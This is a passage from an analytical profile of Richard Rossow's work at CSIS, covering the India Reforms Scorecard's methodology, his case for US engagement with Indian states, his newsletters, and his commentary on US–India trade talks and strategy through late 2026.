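The partial scores are even harder to compare. On the current list, 12 of the 30 items have no intermediate stage, so a government gets no credit for going halfway. Labor law is the clearest example. India used to require companies with 100 or more workers to get permission before laying anyone off. In 2018 CSIS gave partial credit when the labor ministry merely relaxed the rules on fixed-term contracts. In late 2025 the government put into force a code that raised the threshold to 300 workers, but CSIS left the item at "not started" because its new target was 1,000. Stricter marking therefore partly explains the drop from 15 partial reforms in the first term to one in the third.

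CSIS does not always apply its published tests strictly. The Jan Vishwas item required Parliament to deal with "all the imprisonment clauses" that hinder business, and CSIS counted more than 26,000 of them. The bill before Parliament in December 2025 covered an estimated 355 provisions, D'Rozario wrote in The Week's *From bills to growth* (2025). CSIS gave the item full credit, although the final law covered only a fraction of the clauses unless it went much further than the bill.

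The choice of reforms also reflects the people CSIS asked. Rossow told News India Times that his team consulted the wish lists of the Confederation of Indian Industry and of USIBC, his former employer. CSIS does not mention asking trade unions or farmers' groups, which might have objected to easier layoffs or to ending minimum crop prices, an item on the scorecard's first list. None of the 30 reforms on that list concerned schools or public health, though both affect growth. CSIS calls the scorecard "unbiased" on its *India Reforms Scorecard* project page. That is reasonable if it means CSIS follows a set procedure and publishes the results whichever party they suit, but the goals are those of people who want freer markets.

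Rossow answers that the list is "not just the foreign investors wish" and includes improvements that help every Indian. His description fits the current list better than the first. Ten of the items for 2014–19 would have opened an industry or raised a limit for foreigners, compared with only four of the current ones. A reader commenting on the Counterview article raised a different objection, that Modi's party had openly ruled out some of the reforms, such as opening supermarkets to foreign chains. Counting those reforms would be unfair in a test of whether the party kept its promises, but CSIS is measuring how far India has moved toward an outside standard.

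A fixed list also leaves out unexpected decisions. In November 2016 the government abruptly canceled the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up most of the cash in circulation. This "demonetization" was perhaps the most disruptive economic decision of Modi's first term, but it did not affect his score. CSIS explained that it had not been on the original list and that its costs and benefits were still in dispute. To add it later, CSIS would have had to decide whether it was a reform. The scorecard also does not deduct points for moves in the wrong direction. CSIS described Modi's policy on trade in goods as largely protectionist, with higher customs duties and more rules requiring local content, but the first-term score does not reflect this.

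### A kinder reading of 2025–26

Some outside analysts have rated Modi's third term more highly than the count does. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credited Modi with "genuine alacrity" over six months in which his government simplified GST, removed the insurance cap, opened nuclear power and signed a trade agreement with the European Union. It expected the new labor codes to matter most. Under the old rules, which tightened as a company hired more people, 95% of Indian industrial firms had fewer than ten workers. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *It's Now or Never* also called 2026 a turning point for long-delayed reforms.

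Of the Lowy Institute's examples, only GST had earned full credit on CSIS's list by December 2025. The institute judged what the government had chosen to do, while CSIS checked 30 reforms it had picked in June 2024. The institute's approach is better for judging whether India is reforming, because it can include the insurance and nuclear laws. The scorecard is more useful for seeing what remains undone. There has been little progress on land acquisition, farm marketing or privatization, and foreign investment in supermarkets and online retail has been on all three lists.

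Rossow's assessments are broader than his scorecard. In January 2026, with one reform complete, he wrote that the government seemed intent on moving faster at home. According to Mullick, Rossow's midterm review in November 2026 described the record as mixed. He saw progress in trade policy, most of which lies outside the 30 items, and wanted the government to return to opening the economy to foreign investment.

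## Work on India's states, newsletters, papers and press commentary

The India Reforms Scorecard rates only the national government, but state governments make many of the decisions that matter most to a factory owner. National law may let a foreign company own all of an Indian factory, but the company still needs land, water, workers and reliable electricity, and it has to deal with a state for most of these. Rossow has made this point since at least 2013, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that Washington should court state leaders.

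### Why he wants Washington to deal with the states

He set out his argument in CSIS's *The United States Still Needs an Indian States Strategy* in July 2024, weeks after Modi lost his parliamentary majority. His first reason is that the states will mostly determine India's progress in education, health care, sanitation, climate and investment, because the Seventh Schedule of India's constitution divides powers between them and the national government. The states have not passed their powers down to cities, so a company with a problem in a large city may still need the state government to solve it.

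In a February 2026 CSIS commentary, *India’s New Ambitions on Trade Must Be Paired with Domestic Reform*, Rossow wrote that investors still needed transparent land acquisition, more flexible labor rules, better electricity pricing and supply, and faster dispute resolution. He said most of this was up to India's 28 states.

His second reason is that regional parties can block national decisions. In 2010 a Congress-led coalition could not win enough support from them to pass the law it wanted on liability for nuclear accidents. By Rossow's account, the compromise Parliament passed instead ruled out any nuclear trade with the United States. After the 2024 election Modi needed the support of the parties that ran Bihar and Andhra Pradesh, which Rossow said gave them "quasi-vetoes" over national policy. American officials knew Andhra Pradesh's chief minister well, but no senior official outside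 the embassy had engaged Nitish Kumar, who had led Bihar for nearly 20 years.

Rossow urged senior US officials to visit more Indian states, as Hillary Clinton did when she went to Tamil Nadu and West Bengal as secretary of state. He wanted the two governments to hold some of their regular meetings in states that get less attention. He also asked American officials to make time for visiting delegations from Indian states, even badly organized ones, and to recruit more US governors to visit India. These requests were modest, but he gave no example of a visit that had led to an investment or changed a regional party's vote in Parliament. He also acknowledged that New Delhi has sometimes been hesitant about American agencies dealing with states directly.

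An American official's relationship with a chief minister may also end at the next election. In 2024 Rossow thought this was becoming less of a problem, because state governments had been winning re-election more often over the previous 30 years. But by May 2026 he put the re-election rate since 2022 at a little over 50%, and voters in Tamil Nadu and West Bengal had just elected parties that had never governed there.

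### What he asks of the states

Bihar is India's poorest state, with 127 million people and an income of around $600 per person in 2021–22. Income per person in Uttar Pradesh, the next poorest, was more than 25% higher. After Kumar's coalition won a large majority in November 2025, Rossow urged the state in *Bihar's Big Chance* to use that majority for economic reform. He thought Bihar should pursue textiles, paper mills and basic chemicals, which create more jobs than the semiconductor plants and data centers most states were seeking. He also wanted looser labor rules than in comparable states, more attention to cities, and private companies in electricity distribution. He conceded that Bihar had had bad experiences with private electricity, but thought it could learn from states where the arrangement had worked better.

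The title of Rossow's April 2026 newsletter, *Potted Plants are Pretty but the Jungle Teems with Life*, is a metaphor for the general point. The potted plants are industries that a state selects and supports with special incentives, and the jungle is the growth a state gets when its land, labor, water and electricity policies suit businesses of every kind.

He turned this into advice for new governments in CSIS's *Mandate to Momentum*, which followed the spring 2026 elections in Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Kerala, Assam and Puducherry. They should first keep their predecessors' reasonable promises to investors. Andhra Pradesh did the opposite after its 2019 election, when a new ruling party changed the plans for the state's capital and tried to revoke recent contracts to buy power. New governments should also make difficult reforms early in their five-year terms, as he advises prime ministers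 to do. Finally, they should plan overseas investment tours months ahead, with fixed dates and venues, so that executives who make investment decisions will come.

Few investors would dispute the advice about contracts, but it is harder to show that general reforms work better than incentives for chosen industries. Rossow himself says that Tamil Nadu has been attracting investment even though some of its basic infrastructure is worse than that of less-developed neighbors. A chief minister can offer an incentive and open the resulting plant within one term, while a successor may get the credit for a better electricity system. Rossow asks states to balance the two approaches. His case for general reforms is stronger for Bihar than for Tamil Nadu, because a poor state is likely to lose a bidding contest against richer ones.

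### The newsletters and state projects

Staff do most of the chair's regular work on the states. Aryan D'Rozario writes States Weekly, which comes out on Wednesdays and made up five of the ten latest items on the chair's page in late November 2026. CSIS says the chair has also led "multiple funded projects" to increase engagement with the states and is, by CSIS's own assessment, "the leading authority on state-level political-economic issues in India".

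The state work often covers electricity. In September 2025 CSIS released *GreenCycles*, a report by Shashwat Kumar, Ammu Susanna Jacob and Nikit Abhyankar on how states should design tenders for solar power with storage. In these tenders, companies bid to supply solar electricity along with batteries that store some of the daytime output for the evening. In October 2026 Kumar, who also writes the chair's commentaries on India's oil purchases, wrote a report with Abhinav Subramaniam on preparing India's electricity utilities to use AI.

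Rossow's newsletter, *U.S.-India Insight*, usually consists of one short essay. CSIS calls it monthly, but its page for the newsletter lists only ten issues from March 2024 to January 2026, or about one every ten weeks, with gaps of one to four months. Five more issues appeared between April and November 2026, which is slightly faster but still not monthly.

The newsletter is probably older than Rossow's time at CSIS. His *These Aren't Your Father's Trade Disputes* (2021) appeared in volume 11, so if CSIS numbers one volume a year, the first came out in 2011, when the chair began. The 2021 issue already covered barriers that remain a problem for the two countries, including India's restrictions on farm imports and on foreign ownership of retailers. South Asian Herald republishes some issues with CSIS's permission.

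### Trade with the United States, 2024–26

A week after the 2024 US presidential election, Rossow predicted in CSIS's *U.S.-India under Trump 2.0* that the new administration would ask India for direct reciprocity in exchange for assistance such as technology transfers. He pointed to Trump's first term, when the United States ended India's trade privileges under a program for developing countries, and India answered American steel and aluminum tariffs with duties on a range of US products. He thought American support for "Make in India", Modi's campaign to expand manufacturing, would probably be the first thing to suffer, but that defense cooperation and a shared concern about China would steady the relationship.

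Rossow was right about the trade tension but underestimated how far it would spread. He expected the United States to soften its stance on Russia, which would have helped India, whose trade with Russia had grown greatly. Instead, the United States put a tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. By July 2026 he was writing that the trade impasse had "hamstrung much of the broader bilateral agenda".

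In February 2025, just before Modi visited Washington, Rossow proposed a way to avoid a trade fight with India. India sold the United States about twice as many goods as it bought, and Trump was likely to demand that it buy more. India also wanted to expand manufacturing, which had slipped from 15% of its economy in 2014 to an estimated 13% in 2023, against a target of 25%. In CSIS's *Avoiding a Renewed U.S.-India Trade Fight* (2025), he suggested that US agencies organize exports of the machinery, raw materials and components that India's new factories would need, so that American exports and Indian manufacturing could grow together. India already had 14 programs that subsidized companies for raising production in certain industries, and it had just removed customs duties on dozens of machines for making batteries.

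The plan would help with the trade balance at first, but the American deficit could widen again if the new factories sold their goods in the United States. American suppliers would also have to compete with Chinese ones. India's imports from the United States did later rise, by 16% to $52.9 billion in the year to March 2026, and its trade surplus with the country fell from $40.9 billion to $34.4 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *From Tariff Tensions To Trade Talks!* (2026). It is not clear from these totals how much of the increase was machinery.

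By September 2025 the trade talks had stalled, and Rossow looked for another channel. The U.S.-India CEO Forum, a group of executives who advise both governments, dated from 2005, but neither government had said whether it would continue. In CSIS's *A Stronger U.S.-India CEO Forum*, he asked the two governments to revive it with a permanent staff, meeting dates set six months ahead, and a role for state leaders. He also wanted the forum to estimate how each of its recommendations would affect jobs, trade and tax revenue.

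He added that the United States should be willing to change too. The forum had mostly discussed reforms for India, while Washington largely ignored Indian requests on skilled immigration, export controls and the Social Security contributions of Indian workers. Asking both countries to change makes the proposal more balanced than much of his work, which is mainly about what India should do. It would still give large companies a regular hearing with both governments, and he did not suggest including labor or consumer groups.

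In January 2026 Rossow wrote that America's "volatile foreign policy" was forcing India to revisit its priorities. At the start of February, Trump announced a trade deal with India. Lokmat Times' *India approached US with calm head* (2026) reported that Rossow praised India for staying calm and keeping agriculture out of the deal. In his commentary that month he said India had negotiated "under duress", but he thought the deal fit India's recent turn away from protectionism. India had finalized six trade agreements in a little over three years. It would cut its tariffs in stages, giving the national and state governments limited time to make Indian producers more competitive. He did not expect American policy to swing back after Trump left office, according to the headline of an interview later that month, The Week's *Inward-looking trade approach likely to persist beyond Trump* (2026).

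The February deal was only a framework, and the American tariffs behind it soon changed. In ANI's *US Tariff Strategy "Wobbly" for Partners* (2026), a news agency report from June, Rossow said the US approach looked "wobbly" to many partners because Trump had used legal powers that did not stand up in court. He objected to the method but said the president "wasn't wrong" to want more parity, since India has many barriers besides tariffs, such as quality control orders, price controls and requirements to manufacture locally.

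Based on his conversations with Indian officials, he also said their main question was which tariff powers the United States would end up with. He thought India was probably negotiating slowly for that reason. This would be sensible, since India would give up lasting protections in exchange for relief from tariffs that a court might cancel anyway.

In July he was more hopeful. A 10% US tariff on all countries was about to expire, and two American investigations of India's trade practices were expected to end, which he thought could clear the way for the first part of a bilateral trade agreement. Regular official meetings on energy, health, agriculture and homeland security had stalled since Trump's return. Looking beyond the trade agreement in CSIS's *The U.S.-India Trade Deal*, Rossow wanted the two governments to improve these dialogues before restarting them. He wanted a larger part for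 India's finance ministry, since it has a crucial role in tariffs and foreign investment limits, and he wanted state governments to join any dialogue on commerce or energy. He also asked for senior American leadership of the two countries' technology initiative, because the lack of it had led to "damaging surprises" for India.

Despite a year and a half of trade disputes, Rossow wrote that the biggest challenge to the US–India relationship was how the two countries dealt with India's smaller neighbors, such as Bangladesh and Nepal. He recommended that they at least share their strategies. His next issue, on September 24, was *India's Trade Deals: Only a Starting Point to Progress*, a title that echoes his February argument.

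As of December 5, 2026, the United States and India have no trade agreement. On November 25, the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 25% on Indian goods after investigating what it considers excess manufacturing capacity in India. The rate could fall to 17% if the two countries reach a deal. India denies having excess capacity. The public can comment on the proposal until January 5, 2027, and hearings begin on January 25.

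An American team held talks in New Delhi from November 30 to December 2 that India's commerce ministry called "positive and forward-looking", according to Business Standard's *India, US hold positive, forward-looking discussions on trade pact* (2026). A few days earlier, the commerce minister had described the trade deal as "close to culmination". There is some reason for doubt, because Atlantic Council's *What it will take for the US and India* (2026) noted in August that the two sides had repeatedly come close before disputes over tariffs and market access stopped them. Modi is expected to go to Florida for the G20 summit later in December, according to IANS's *India, US conclude fresh round of trade deal talks (Lead)* (2026), and trade will probably come up again there.

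### Strategy, defense and the Quad

Rossow's longest recent paper, *India's Future Strategic Choices: Complications of Mass*, is about foreign policy. He argues that India will find it harder to avoid taking sides as it grows. CSIS published the paper in December 2025 as part of a project on the Global South.

India wants "strategic autonomy", which means working with rival powers without committing to any of them. So far, Rossow says, it has been large enough for others to notice but small enough to stay flexible. Its economic tools abroad are modest. It gave $667 million in aid in the year to March 2023, most of it to tiny Bhutan, and its companies invested about $4 billion in equity abroad. India has therefore relied on symbolism and on bringing countries together, for example at three summits where 125 developing countries shared their priorities. As its economy grows and its weapons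 improve, its choices will matter more to other countries, and they will press it harder to take sides.

China is the main reason Rossow expects India to lean toward the United States. The two countries dispute their border, where soldiers died in a clash in 2020, and India buys about five times as much from China as it sells there. China's navy is increasingly active in the Indian Ocean, and China invests heavily in Pakistan. Other developing countries cannot protect India from this, and almost all of its Indo-Pacific partners trade more with China than with any other country. India therefore needs help from the United States and its allies, and Rossow says this need arguably undermines its autonomy.

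Growth might also have the opposite effect, because large countries are harder to pressure. Rossow allows for this in his conclusion, suggesting that India could use its leadership of developing countries to define autonomy in its own way, but he does not consider pressure from Washington. The paper leaves out the 50% US tariff of August 2025, probably because he had written most of it earlier. It gives the age of the Dalai Lama, who turned 90 that July, as 89. The tariff weakens Rossow's conclusion that India's security and prosperity depend most on the United States and its partners, since it gave India a reason to limit that dependence.

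His writing on defense is mostly brief and favorable. In the paper he calls India a principal driver of the four-country Quad. In November 2024 he credited Trump's first administration with turning the Quad into a regular cabinet-level meeting, easing defense export controls for India and starting a joint exercise for all three military services. He also co-wrote CSIS's *Tech Edge* report of January 2026 with 13 others.

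### Press commentary

In October 2026 CSIS listed 193 "In the News" entries for Rossow. Of the eight latest, from January to August, three were in Bloomberg, three from CNBC and its Indian channel, and one each in The Economist and The Wall Street Journal. Some covered his specialty, including India's budget and the February trade deal. Others covered Pakistan's diplomatic gains from the Iran war and the anger over an Indian nationalist leader's appearance in the United States. Reporters evidently consult him on India in general as well as on its economy. The list omits his interview with The Week and his comments to ANI from the same months.

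Many of his comments put bad news in perspective. In 2025 he told The Washington Times that US–India relations were at "a low point", but added that such moments always feel more significant than they are. He had seen the relationship recover before, though he also has a professional interest in its recovery. A year later he was still writing about a prolonged impasse.

The 193 entries are evidence that journalists find him useful, and his conversations with Indian officials show that he has access to them, but neither shows that governments follow his advice. Even if Washington did what he asked, it would be hard to know whether he was the reason. When he called for more engagement with India's states in 2024, for example, the State Department already had a new unit for working with state and local leaders around the world.
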